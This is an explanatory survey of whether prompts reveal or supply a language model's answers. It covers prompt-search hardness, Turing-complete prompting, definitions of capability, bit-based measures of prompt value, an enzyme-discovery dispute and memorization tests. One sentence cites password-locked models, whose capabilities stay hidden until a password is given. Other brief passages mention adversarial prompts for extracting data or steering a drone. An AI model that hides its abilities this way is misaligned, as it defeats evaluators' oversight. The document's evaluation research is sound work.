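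Their problem takes as given a transformer, a task made up of question-answer pairs, and three positive numbers α, c and p. The question is whether a hard prompt exists that meets two conditions:

1. Placed in front of every question, it brings the average loss on the task down to α or less.
2. It has at most c × Lᵖ tokens, where L is the length of the longest answer.

Yu and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The second condition is needed because checking an extremely long prompt would not be quick. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

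The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a prompt search. A 3-SAT problem has N variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Yu and colleagues build a transformer and a task from the list as follows:

1. The vocabulary has one token for each variable and one for each clause.
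2. The prompt represents a choice of values. A variable counts as true if its token makes up at least 1/N of the text, and as false if the token is absent or very rare. The prompt "A A A B B B" makes A and B true and C false.
3. The task has a single question, which is the token for the first clause. The correct answer consists of the tokens for the remaining clauses in order.
4. The weights are such that, after a clause's token, the next clause's token is the most probable one only if the prompt's choice of values makes the current clause true. After the last clause, the next token is the symbol that ends the output.
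5. The number α is ln 2, so the full answer must have a probability of at least one half. A prompt that achieves this exists if the 3-SAT problem has a solution, apart from solutions in which all variables have the same value, and these are easy to check directly.

A fast method for finding prompts would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. The constructed task has only one question, so the result holds even for a single question-answer pair. Yu and colleagues prove the same for greedy decoding, where the output must match the answer exactly. Finding the prompt with the lowest loss is at least as hard.

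The theorem concerns the worst case over all transformers and tasks. Its proof uses a network with one attention layer, whose weights Yu and colleagues chose by hand to imitate a logic problem. The theorem doesn't show that prompts for a particular trained model are hard to find, and many practical instances of NP-complete problems are easy to solve. Yu and colleagues add that their result on the lowest loss does not extend to the usual gradient-based searches, which stop at a prompt that no small change improves.

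Trained models also differ from the constructed network in that most of them can copy text from the prompt, so anyone who knows the answer to a single question can write a prompt that contains it, without any search. Searching takes a lot of computation when the prompt isn't allowed to contain the answer, or when one short prompt has to work for many questions. In both cases the searcher needs the correct answers from the start, because the search scores every candidate prompt against them.

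## Why does producing an answer not show the skill that produces it?

A skill covers many problems, but a successful prompt shows a correct answer to only one. Someone who can multiply gets the right product for almost any pair of numbers, including pairs they have never seen. A prompt that leads a model to write 4042 after "47 × 86 =" shows that one input produces one output, which can happen without any multiplication. Researchers disagree about what else is needed for the skill to count as the model's own, mostly about how much the prompt may contribute to the answer.

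### One output and a whole function

A model can multiply to the extent that it gives the correct product across the whole range of number pairs when asked the same way each time. Reachability requires only that some prompt produce the correct product for one pair, and the prompt may be different for each pair.

Even the identity function can produce every output, but a user can get the proof of a theorem from it only by typing in the proof. Jiang and Haghtalab deliberately separate the question of whether a network can produce an output from whether it does anything complex or interesting with its input.

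Luck can also produce a right answer. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and draws every token at random from the vocabulary. It has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof of any theorem, but it has hardly any abilities. Short answers require less luck. If the right answer is 4042, a program that guesses four-digit numbers at random has about a 67% chance of producing it at least once in 10,000 outputs.

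One remedy is to require a high success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the probability of a correct solution stays above a fixed margin, which excludes lucky guesses. But the giveaway prompt could still pass, since it may produce 4042 every time. To detect this, the tester has to vary the question as well as repeat it.

Even someone who answers many questions correctly can lack the skill being tested. Harding and Sharadin describe Kevin, who correctly sorts a collection of vases into Ming originals and forgeries. He may have memorised the labels, or he may be sorting by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Either way, he would probably fail on a well-preserved forgery he had never seen. They also cite BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of logical inference. Much of the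 score came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

### When the prompt is a program

A prompt can also contain a method without containing any answers. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that a single transformer of fixed size can compute anything that a computer can, provided that the prompt contains the right program. The technical term is that prompting is Turing-complete. Their construction works as follows:

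1. Every computable function has a program for a very simple machine. The machine has two endless tapes, whose cells each hold a 0 or a 1, and a head that points to one cell on each tape. An instruction can move a head one cell, write a digit, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a certain digit, or stop.
2. The prompt is this program, spelled out in a small, fixed set of tokens. The input comes after it.
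3. The transformer carries out the program and writes down the steps as it goes. Since it can read everything it has written, it can reconstruct the contents of the tapes at any point.
4. When the program stops, a simple routine reads the answer off this record.

One example is the function that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. On the tape, each input digit takes up two cells, a 1 followed by the digit, so that 00 can mean blank. The head starts at the first cell, and six instructions are enough: (1) move right; (2) if the cell holds 0, go to instruction 5; (3) write 0; (4) stop; (5) write 1; (6) stop. If the input is 1, the tape begins with 11. The machine changes the second cell to 0, leaving 10, the code for 0.

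A program for addition is longer, but it stays the same for every input, however long the numbers are. Qiu and colleagues point out that this rules out the trivial explanations. The transformer can't have memorised all computable functions, because there are infinitely many and it has finitely many weights. The prompt can't list the answers, because it is finite and there can be infinitely many inputs. The routines that convert the input and read off the answer run too quickly to do the computation themselves.

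The transformer can follow instructions in order without mistakes, much like a computer's processor, but it contributes nothing specific to addition. The prompt supplies the whole method. Its writer has to know how to add, but doesn't need to know any particular sum. So a correct answer doesn't show that the transformer had a latent skill at addition, and the prompt doesn't supply the answer either.

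The theorem is about what a transformer can be built to do. Qiu and colleagues chose the weights and assumed exact arithmetic, and the precision the transformer needs grows slowly with the length of the computation. They don't show that a trained model can follow a long program without errors. The transformer also needs the written steps, since an earlier proof showed that transformers without them can't even tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

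### Examples that only name the task

At the other extreme, a prompt may contribute no method at all. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) did better at many tasks when the prompt contained solved examples. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argue that the examples often just tell the model which of its already learned tasks to perform, which they call task location. A common interpretation had been that GPT-3 learned the tasks from the examples. But a handful of French sentences with English translations can't teach the vocabulary and grammar of French, so a model that then translates new sentences must have learned French in training.

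If this is right, a prompt that names the task clearly should work without examples. Reynolds and McDonell tested this on French-to-English translation with two versions of GPT-3. Their simplest prompt gave the French phrase after "French:" and then "English:". The table shows BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation.

| Prompt | Babbage (smaller) | Curie (larger) |
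|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple prompt, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple prompt, one example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple prompt, ten examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |

On the larger model, the simple prompt without examples beat OpenAI's format with ten, and adding ten examples to the simple prompt barely improved its score. On the smaller model, the simple prompt without examples scored slightly below OpenAI's format with ten. A single example lowered scores on both models. Reynolds and McDonell concluded from the outputs that the model had treated the example as part of a continuing story.

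The results support task location for translation, the only task Reynolds and McDonell tested in detail, but they don't rule out that examples also teach something. OpenAI reported a score of 38.3, higher than any in the table, using 64 examples and a model that was probably the same size as Curie. The comparison is uncertain, though, because Reynolds and McDonell got lower scores than OpenAI even when they copied its prompts.

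The argument also depends on how much the prompt can teach. Ten examples can't teach a model a language, but they can easily teach it an invented rule such as "swap the first and last letters". Researchers use control experiments with invented tasks and altered examples to try to separate what the model already knew from what it learned from the prompt.

### Would the model succeed if it tried?

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin wanted a definition of capability that covers all these cases. They identify the model with its weights and architecture. Everything else, including the prompt and the token sampling method, is a background condition, like the lighting in the room where Kevin inspects his vases. A prompting strategy is any rule that turns a question into an input for the model.

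They believe most practitioners implicitly use a simple definition: a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of background conditions. This definition is too generous because a prompting strategy can be any rule. One possible strategy replaces "47 × 86" with "Output 4042", "53 × 68" with "Output 3604", and so on for every pair of numbers. A model that can only copy would then reliably give the right product.

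Their own definition, which adds a condition, is that a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across problems whenever its output is best explained as being directed at X. They call producing such output "trying" for short and do not assume that the model has intentions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the same definition.

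To find out whether an output was an attempt at X, they propose two checks:

1. The output should change when the question changes in a way that matters for X.
2. The output should stay the same when only the wording changes.

If a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" by adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", the answer is right, but it stays at 57 when 23 becomes 24, so the model wasn't trying to add. If the prompt instead asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happens to write 57, the number will probably change when "plus" replaces the plus sign, which shows that the model wasn't adding.

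An evaluator then discards outputs that fail the checks and measures how often the model succeeds on the rest. If few outputs remain, the evidence is weak.

In the first check, the tester has to change the question and leave the rest of the input alone. If the strategy writes a new prompt for the new question, the answer will change correctly even if the model is only copying it from the prompt. The check also helps with partial hints, such as "50 × 86 is 4300 and 3 × 86 is 258" in front of "47 × 86 =". If 47 becomes 48 and the hint stays, a model that multiplies will write 4128, while a model that only subtracts the two given numbers will still write 4042.

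Harding and Sharadin acknowledge several limits. No test of behaviour can separate two skills that always lead to the same outputs. For some tasks, such as translation, nearly any change to the input matters, so the second check has nothing to test. It can be unclear how much rewording is enough to rule out memorisation. In such cases researchers may have to look inside the model. An old philosophical counterexample describes a person who would dance well if she tried but whose nerves make trying impossible. A model that training had made completely unwilling to write hate speech would be in a similar position, and it seems odd to say that it can still write such speech. Harding and Sharadin suggest an amendment that considers only actions the model has some real likelihood of taking.

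Their definition also deals less well with prompts that contain methods than with prompts that contain answers. For example, it doesn't settle the case of Qiu and colleagues' transformer, which has an addition program in its prompt. The transformer's output changes correctly with the numbers, which suggests that it is trying to add. But its output also changes if somebody alters an instruction in the program and leaves the question alone, which suggests that it is only following instructions.

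### Counting the prompt as part of the system

One way to avoid this problem is to ask what the model and the prompt can do together. The transformer with its addition program can add, regardless of which part supplies the skill. Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary of a model as largely a matter of convention and suggest counting anything that stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model. They would treat a language model and the program around it as a new model once the program becomes complex enough.

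This makes sense for a finished product, since customers never use the bare network. A company may add standing instructions, or a filter that blocks certain outputs. With a perfect filter, the product can't produce hate speech even if the model inside it can. Someone deciding whether the product is safe to sell needs to know what it can produce with these additions in place. But if the company publishes the weights, other people can run the model without the filter, so that decision requires knowing what the model itself can produce.

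This approach works when one prompt stays fixed across many questions. If a person writes a new prompt for each question, they become part of the system, and its success may be mostly due to them. Harding and Sharadin therefore separate claims about what a model can do from claims about what users can do with it. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that can't create malware by itself.

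### What the prompter had to know

Another approach is to ask whether the prompter needed to know the answer. To make a model repeat a text, the prompter must already have that text. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that an attacker therefore can't use this method to get personal data or weapons instructions.

A student who answers an exam question correctly gets the credit even though the teacher already knew the answer, because the question doesn't contain it. Measures in bits can show how much of the answer a prompt supplies, not just whether it supplies it.

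Even if the prompter doesn't know the answer, the model may not have found it alone. An automatic search can put the answer into a prompt that no human has read, or a person can try forty prompts and stop when the output looks right. How much the person contributes by choosing when to stop depends on the question. If the task is to factor a large number, anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying, so the model has done the hard part. But on a yes-or-no question, a person who knows when to stop has supplied the whole answer.

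Knowledge is also irrelevant if the output is an action. In Jiang and Haghtalab's example, an attacker may know exactly which path would make a drone hit a target at destructive speed and only need the drone to fly it.

### What sampling can prove

People who work with language models have a saying that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. The second half is true. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model that fails a test to a child who fails because she misunderstands the wording of a question. A model that can't answer in the required format may still give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Many failures with varied prompts make it more likely that the skill is absent, but never certain.

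A correct answer shows that a model has the relevant knowledge only if the prompt didn't supply it and the number of samples was small compared with the number of plausible guesses. A prompt that gives away the answer fails the first condition, and 10,000 random guesses at a four-digit answer fail the second. Even when both conditions hold, the model may know only the answer. For example, it may have memorised the product of 47 × 86 in training without being able to multiply.

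### An enzyme system and a black hole

In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that agents running on its model Claude had discovered an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA next to the gene for such an enzyme and the gene for an unknown protein. The enzyme was already known from earlier studies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, and the claimed discovery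 is the system around it.

A few days later, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputed that Claude had made the discovery on its own. He said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts.

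The match alone is weak evidence of copying, since two correct descriptions of the same system would match anyway. The team's findings could have reached the agents through the agents' instructions or through Claude's weights. The instructions may have contained the findings, but the press accounts don't give their wording. A conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so the findings could have come through the weights only if Anthropic trained on the conversations, which it denies. The agents may also have found the system independently. The Hindustan Times reports that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, so other researchers were working on similar systems.

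The case also shows a weakness in asking what the prompter knew. If Claude had learned the findings in training, Anthropic's scientists could have known nothing about them and Claude would still have got the answer from people.

Even a fully independent discovery would be only one output. Judging the skill behind it would require knowing how many of the 20 selected leads turn out to be real and whether the same instructions work for other types of enzyme. When Anthropic announced the results, scientists had not yet reviewed them, and the system's function was unknown.

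In OpenAI's November 2025 report on GPT-5 in science, the model reportedly found the symmetries of a black-hole problem (transformations that leave the equations unchanged) only after someone gave it a simpler warm-up problem. The conversation itself may therefore have helped the model find the answer.

Failing the harder problem before the warm-up wouldn't show that GPT-5 lacked the skill to solve it. The warm-up was an easier problem with a different answer, so it didn't give away the harder one's answer, but how much credit the model deserves depends on how the warm-up was chosen. If physicists routinely try the simple case first, someone who didn't know the answer could have chosen the same warm-up, and the model deserves most of the credit. If the choice depended on knowing what the symmetries looked like, the warm-up gave away part of the solution.

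METR's rule for evaluators gives no credit for hints specific to one task. Under that rule, a failure without the warm-up would count as a real limitation unless the advice to start with a simpler case also helps on other problems. Evaluators could test this by giving GPT-5 that general advice on a set of problems chosen beforehand and letting it pick its own warm-ups.

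## How much of an answer does the prompt supply?

One can measure a prompt's contribution by comparing how hard an answer is for the model to produce with the prompt and without it. Researchers usually express the difference in bits, the unit of information theory. Rafael Pass's *The Value of a Prompt* develops this measure in detail, including for models that think before they answer. The measure separates weak hints from strong ones, but a hint that teaches a method can have the same value as one that states the answer.

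### Probabilities, bits and shortest programs

The less likely an output is, the more bits it takes to single it out. An output with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/4 takes two, and one with probability P takes −log₂ P. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all" has probability 0.44 and takes about 1.2 bits, while "that" has probability 0.08 and takes about 3.6. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its bits are the sum of its tokens' bits.

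In the 1960s, Andrei Kolmogorov and other mathematicians found a way to count the bits in a single text without any probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text z, written K(z), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints z. A million zeros have a low complexity because a short loop can print them. A million random digits have a high one, since almost no program for them is much shorter than a list of the digits. If the program may also read a second text p, it can sometimes be shorter, and K(z | p) is the length of the shortest program of this kind. The algorithmic mutual information between p and z is the number of bits that p saves:

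I(p : z) = K(z) − K(z | p)

If z is a random file of 10,000 bits and p is its first half, a program that can read p needs to contain only the second half to output z, so p saves about 5,000 bits.

This seems a natural definition of what a prompt contributes, but no program can compute K for every text, and K ignores running time. Achille and Soatto (2025) point out in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that one can prove a theorem without studying any mathematics by going through all possible proofs until a checker accepts one. A short program can do this, so even a deep proof has low complexity, and a hint that would shorten the search by a thousand years reduces K by almost no bits.

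### Prompt value for a model that answers directly

Pass solves the first problem by putting the language model in the place of the computer. A model's sampler can take all its randomness from a single number between 0 and 1. Each possible output has its own stretch of this range, as wide as the output's probability, and the model writes the output whose stretch contains the number. The "program" for an output consists of just enough binary digits of the number to guarantee that it falls in the right stretch. An output with probability 1/8 has a stretch one-eighth wide, which takes about three digits. Pass proves that the shortest program exceeds −log₂ P by less than two digits, so he can work with probabilities directly. The prompt value of p for the output z is

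value = log₂ ( P(z | p) / P(z) )

where P(z) is the probability of z without p.

Suppose a model writes a certain proof with probability 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion) without a hint and 2⁻⁴ (one in 16) with one. The proof takes 40 bits without the hint and 4 bits with it, so the hint is worth 36 bits and makes the proof 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, times as likely. No hint can be worth more than 40 bits for this proof, because a probability can't exceed one. A misleading hint has a negative value, such as −10 bits if it lowers the probability to 2⁻⁵⁰.

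An evaluator who has the text of a proof can measure its probability without waiting for the model to write it, even if that probability is one in a trillion. The evaluator runs the model on the text once with the hint and once without, and records the probability of each next token. For a text of n tokens, this means recording 2(n + 1) probabilities, including the two for the symbol that ends the output.

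*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) shows that in the classical theory a prompt can save at most about as many bits as its own complexity. Prompt value can exceed this limit when the reference machine is a language model, where a single token can be worth hundreds of bits. Pass compares this to a short key that unlocks a long encrypted message. The password-locked models described earlier are an example, since the password can raise a solution's probability enormously. A short prompt with a very high value therefore suggests that much of the output was already in the weights.

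### Charging for thinking time

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning, called thinking, before their output. Without a hint, such a model may still find the decisive idea after more thinking. Comparing probabilities after equal amounts of thinking would miss this, so Pass lets the unaided model think for longer and penalizes the extra time.

His procedure samples one run of thinking and considers every point at which the thinking could have stopped. At each point, the cost in bits has two parts, and the cost of the run is the lowest total:

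cost = min over t of [ −log₂ P(z | p, first t tokens of thinking) + log₂ κ(t) ]

Here κ(t) is the compute, measured in tokens, used by an attempt that includes t tokens of thinking. In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length.

For example, suppose an unaided model does best after 4,096 tokens, when it produces the proof with probability 1/4. Its total is 14 bits, 2 for the probability and 12 for the tokens. With the hint, the model needs only 256 tokens to reach a probability of 1/2, for a total of 1 + 8 = 9 bits, so the hint is worth 5 bits. Without any thinking, the hint might have been worth 36 bits to the same model, because the model would have had no chance to work out the idea for itself.

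These bits can be converted into a difference in sampling cost. Suppose we keep the thinking fixed and sample the output repeatedly until the proof appears. Without the hint, the model needs four attempts on average at 4,096 tokens each, or 16,384 tokens. With the hint, it needs two attempts on average at 256 tokens each, or 512 tokens. The ratio is 32, or 2⁵. Pass proves that, in general, if the value is b bits, reproducing the output typically takes 2ᵇ times as many tokens without the prompt as with it.

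"Typical" refers to the median. Thinking is random, so the cost varies from run to run. Pass takes the median cost over many runs with the prompt and over many runs without it, and defines the prompt value as the difference. One run in a billion that happens to find the decisive idea hardly changes the median, but it can almost entirely determine the average. A median can also be estimated from a moderate number of runs. For 64 runs with the prompt and 64 without, Pass's error bound gives a probability of at least 97% that each sample median lies between the true 30th and 70th percentiles of its distribution.

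### Twelve word problems

Pass tried the measure on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with step-by-step solutions. He drew 100 problems at random from its training set and kept the first twelve whose solutions had at least three steps. For each problem, he tested the first step of the written solution as the prompt. In one problem, a man sees 300 birds at a lake on the first day. The number doubles on the second day and falls by 200 on the third, and the model has to find how many he saw in all. The first step gives the doubled number, 600, so the model still has to work out 400 for the third day and add the three numbers to get 1,300.

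Pass used a small model with 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model, R1. He ran each problem 64 times with the step and 64 times without it. He placed the step inside the model's own thinking, as if the model had already written it, because in a preliminary comparison the step had much less effect in the user's message. He weighted each generated token 32 times as heavily as a token the model only reads, since models can read many tokens at once but must write them one by one.

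For six of the twelve problems, the step had a positive value at the median and at the 20th and 80th percentiles of cost. For the other six, its effect was harmful, negligible or mixed, even though the step was always correct. In several of these, the step helped some runs and hurt others, so the median alone would have been misleading.

When the model doesn't think first, the probability formula gives nearly the opposite result for the six successes. In five of them, the step made the right answer less likely when the model had to answer immediately. The step helped only once the model began thinking, because runs with the step then reached a high probability of the right answer sooner.

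Pass also repeated the calculation with all thinking counted at the lower rate used for reading. For several problems the step's value then fell to nearly zero, which suggests that it had only saved the model some writing. For others a large advantage remained, so the step may have steered the model towards the answer in a way that longer thinking did not. Twelve problems and one small model are too few to show how often either happens, and Pass offers the experiment only as an illustration. The model may also have seen the problems before, since they come from a public training set.

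### Earlier measures and lucky runs

The formula for models without thinking has predecessors. In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) measure how much of an AI-assisted text comes from the person who wrote the prompt by dividing the prompt value by the total number of bits in the output. In the proof example, 36 of the 40 bits come from the hint, a contribution of 90%.

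They tested the score on abstracts, news articles, patents and poems that models wrote from a full draft, a summary, a title or just a subject. The less the prompt contained, the lower the score. They also showed people 1,500 pairs of cases and asked which case in each pair involved more human contribution, and the score matched 95.93% of the judgments. But they included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most of the disagreements came from pairs that differed by less than 0.2, so the score is least reliable on close cases.

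Xie and colleagues' criterion does not count thinking or computation, so for the word problems it would give the same misleading result as the simple formula.

Achille and Soatto do count computation, starting from the observation that randomness can make a search look faster than it is. Suppose a program is searching for an unknown string of 20 binary digits that a checker will recognise. Trying every string takes about 2²⁰ steps. A program that guesses the first five digits and tries all possibilities for the rest takes only 2¹⁵ steps, but it succeeds in only one run in 2⁵. Dividing the steps by the probability of success gives 2²⁰ for both programs. Achille and Soatto use this ratio to measure how much computation a search really takes. For tasks with several routes to an accepted answer, they take the lowest value of t / F(t), where F(t) is the chance of success within t steps.

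They then ask how much a prompt speeds up the search. If the prompt saves b bits in describing a particular chain of thinking that leads to the answer, the search for that chain becomes 2ᵇ times as fast. Ten well-chosen bits, which fit in one or a few tokens, cut the time by a factor of about 1,000. A prompt that is a complete plan saves all the bits, leaving only the time the model needs to write out the solution.

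Achille and Soatto's measure differs from Pass's mainly in how it treats rare lucky runs. Suppose one unaided run in a million finds the decisive idea within 1,000 tokens, and every other run leaves the answer at a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. Achille and Soatto's measure is 1,000 divided by one millionth, which is a billion tokens, or about 2³⁰. Pass's median comes from a typical run, so it is above 2⁴⁰. If a hint lowers both measures to 2⁹, it counts as about 21 bits by Achille and Soatto's measure and more than 31 by Pass's.

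For someone who can recognise a right answer and restart the model as often as necessary, the lower figure is the realistic one. Pass's reproduction experiment keeps the thinking of a typical run and resamples only the output, so it can't benefit from a lucky start. He objects to the other measure on practical grounds, because an evaluator who has seen only a few thousand runs will probably have missed the lucky one and will get the wrong value. In general, estimating that value can take exponentially many samples. Pass shows that the two approaches agree for checkable tasks if one considers every percentile instead of only the median and adds a term for rarity. In the example, reaching the one-in-a-million run takes 10 bits for its 1,000 tokens and 20 for its rarity, which again gives 30.

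Other researchers measure the size of the prompt. Pass describes a 2026 proposal by Adrian Cosma, who defines the complexity of a text as the length of the shortest prompt that makes a model print it under deterministic decoding. The only known general way to compute this is to go through the possible prompts. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) also treats the prompt as the program, but uses a second model to measure the prompt's size instead of counting its length.

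### What counts as the output

Each of these measures needs an exact target text, and the choice of text can change the result completely. Pass gives the example of a model that proves a conjecture without any help. Somebody appends a random string to the proof, treats the combined text as the output, and gives the model a prompt containing only the random string. With a 20-token string and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the prompt is credited with about 312 bits, almost nine times as many as the 36-bit hint, although it contributed nothing to the mathematics.

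Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, used this weakness to test Xie and colleagues' score. They asked models to write news articles from a title and to copy eight random identifiers, such as "PX-7A9-A11", into the text. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average score rose from 0.55 to 0.75, above the score for prompts that contained the article's key ideas. The score averages the parts of the text, weighted by how many bits each part takes, and random identifiers take many bits. If an article's body takes 80% of the bits and scores 0.40, and the identifiers take 20% and score 0.95, the whole text scores 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51.

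They then kept the text fixed and changed only the scoring model's prompt. Seven models each scored 300 padded articles with and without the identifiers in the prompt. Including the identifiers raised the score in all 2,100 cases, with average gains of 32 to 51 percentage points depending on the model. Identifiers of the same form but with different values produced only part of the gain. Much of the gain therefore came from exact copying.

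The number is still a correct count of the bits the prompt supplied, since the identifiers did come from the prompt. Amin and colleagues grant that the identifiers count if contribution means every bit a prompt supplies. The error is treating all bits as equally important. Where a checker exists, Pass proposes making its verdict the output. The model then has to produce a proof that the checker accepts, and any padding no longer affects the calculation. For outputs that no program can check, he suggests having a model reword the text while keeping its meaning, then measuring the prompt's value for the new version. He has not yet tried this.

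### The baseline and the probabilities

A prompt value also depends on the baseline, which is what the model receives without the prompt. Suppose a model begins its output with 4042 with probability 2⁻²⁰ when it receives nothing, 2⁻⁴ when it receives the question "47 × 86 =", and 2⁻¹ when it receives the question and a hint. The question and hint together are worth 19 bits compared with nothing, and the hint is worth 3 bits compared with the question alone. Measuring what the hint adds therefore requires a baseline that includes the question.

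A badly worded baseline prompt inflates the measured value of any prompt that replaces it. If the baseline doesn't mention that the answer must be a bare number, the model may write a full sentence, which makes the exact answer "4042" unlikely. An instruction about the format can then be worth many bits even though it contains nothing about multiplication. Under METR's rule on spurious failures, a fair baseline for judging a model's skill should include all such general instructions.

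It is often unclear what the full prompt was. Amin and colleagues found that the articles DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote with the eight identifiers scored 0.85 on average when the scorer had the complete prompt, but 0.15 when it had only the title request. An auditor who sees only what the user typed would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from a company that logs the complete prompt. *Value Over Language Model* (2026) raises a related objection, that someone who reads only the finished document has no prompt to put into the formula. Xie and colleagues offer an estimate that uses the text alone, but when Amin and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, appending eight random identifiers raised the estimate from 0.36 to 0.68.

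The formulas also require token probabilities, which many companies don't release. Xie and colleagues used open models as substitutes to score texts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The ranking from full draft to bare subject stayed the same, though the substitute's probabilities are not those of the model that wrote the text. Pass's measure for thinking models requires even more access, because an evaluator has to cut off the thinking at every point and read the probabilities there.

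Checkable tasks avoid this problem. If the output is the checker's verdict, the prompt value is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the median token counts needed to reach an accepted answer without and with the prompt. An evaluator can measure both medians by running the model and counting tokens. If the median is 8,000 tokens without the prompt and 1,000 with it, the value is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. At least half of the runs must succeed both with and without the prompt, because otherwise a median is infinite.

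### How small an answer key is

Converting answers into bits also shows how short a prompt can be and still encode them. If all four options of a multiple-choice question are equally likely, specifying the right one takes 2 bits, so specifying the answers to 100 such questions takes 200 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Thirteen tokens can carry about 203 bits, so there are more 13-token prompts than possible answer keys for the test.

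A prompt can give away the answers only if the model can decode it, so having enough possible prompts is not sufficient. No ordinary model has learned a code that turns 13 arbitrary tokens into 100 answers. A plain list of letters works better, but it takes up to 100 tokens and helps only if the model can match each letter to its question. A list that identifies each question by its subject might take a dozen tokens per question.

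A partial answer key can be much smaller than a full one. If a model already answers 90 of the 100 questions correctly, the prompt has to correct only ten answers. Specifying which ten takes about 44 bits, and specifying the right one of the three remaining options for each takes another 16. Four tokens can carry the total of 60 bits. A four-token answer key could therefore in principle produce a gain of ten percentage points on a short test, but it could not produce the same gain on a test of 10,000 questions.

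In the classical theory, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proves that no algorithm, even a random one, can reliably create a string that shares a lot of information with a given text. But a prompt search can get the bits in a key from the correct answers it uses to score candidates.

A prompt's value can differ greatly from its capacity. If a model is confident in a wrong option and gives the right one a probability of only 1/1,024, two bits are enough to name the right option, but naming it is worth 10 bits. A 13-token answer key to 100 such questions would be worth about 1,000 bits, far more than the tokens can carry. A value above the prompt's capacity is therefore weaker evidence that the model knew the answers when they are multiple-choice than when they are a long text.

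### Method or answer

Even an accurate prompt value doesn't show what kind of help the prompt gave. For the question "47 × 86 =", suppose the plain prompt yields 4042 with probability 1/16. If the advice to check the arithmetic raises this to 1/2, the advice is worth 3 bits. If the giveaway prompt raises it to nearly 1, it is worth nearly 4 bits. A weaker giveaway, such as "The answer may be 4042", could also be worth exactly 3 bits.

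An evaluator can tell the two kinds of prompt apart by computing the same prompt's value on other questions. The advice might have a value of 3 bits on each of 1,000 multiplications, while the giveaway prompt would have a negative value on nearly all of them. The average over many questions is therefore more informative than the value on any single one.

But a prompt that contains a complete method also has a high value on every question. The addition program that Qiu and colleagues put into their transformer's prompt would raise the probability of the right sum for any pair of numbers, just as good advice would for a model that already knew how to add. Prompt value measures how much easier the answer became, so it doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

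## When a model prints a known text, did it come from the model or the prompt?

Anyone who knows a text in advance can compare its length with that of the prompt that produces it. If the text is much longer, the counting argument implies that most of it came from the weights. Researchers have turned this comparison into a rule for deciding what a model has memorized, and courts in New York and Munich have heard arguments over the same question.

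### The adversarial compression ratio

Under a simple definition, a model has memorized a text if some prompt makes the model print it. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, reject this definition because a model that can copy text from its prompt would count as having memorized everything. Another common test is to give the model the opening of a text and check whether it writes the rest. A company can keep its chatbot from completing the text by instructing it not to quote, without changing the weights.

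Their alternative is the adversarial compression ratio. For a model M and a text y, it is

ACR(M, y) = (tokens in y) / (tokens in the shortest prompt that makes M print y)

The model must print the text y exactly under greedy decoding. In the experiments, y counts as memorized if the ratio of its length to that of the shortest prompt that produces it is above 1. Suppose y has 24 tokens. A giveaway prompt containing a three-token instruction and y itself has 27 tokens, so the ratio is 24/27, or about 0.9. If a two-token prompt also works, the ratio is 12.

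The search for the shortest prompt starts with five random tokens and improves them with greedy coordinate gradient, the method Bhargava and colleagues also used. After a success, the next attempt uses one token fewer, and after a failure it uses five more.

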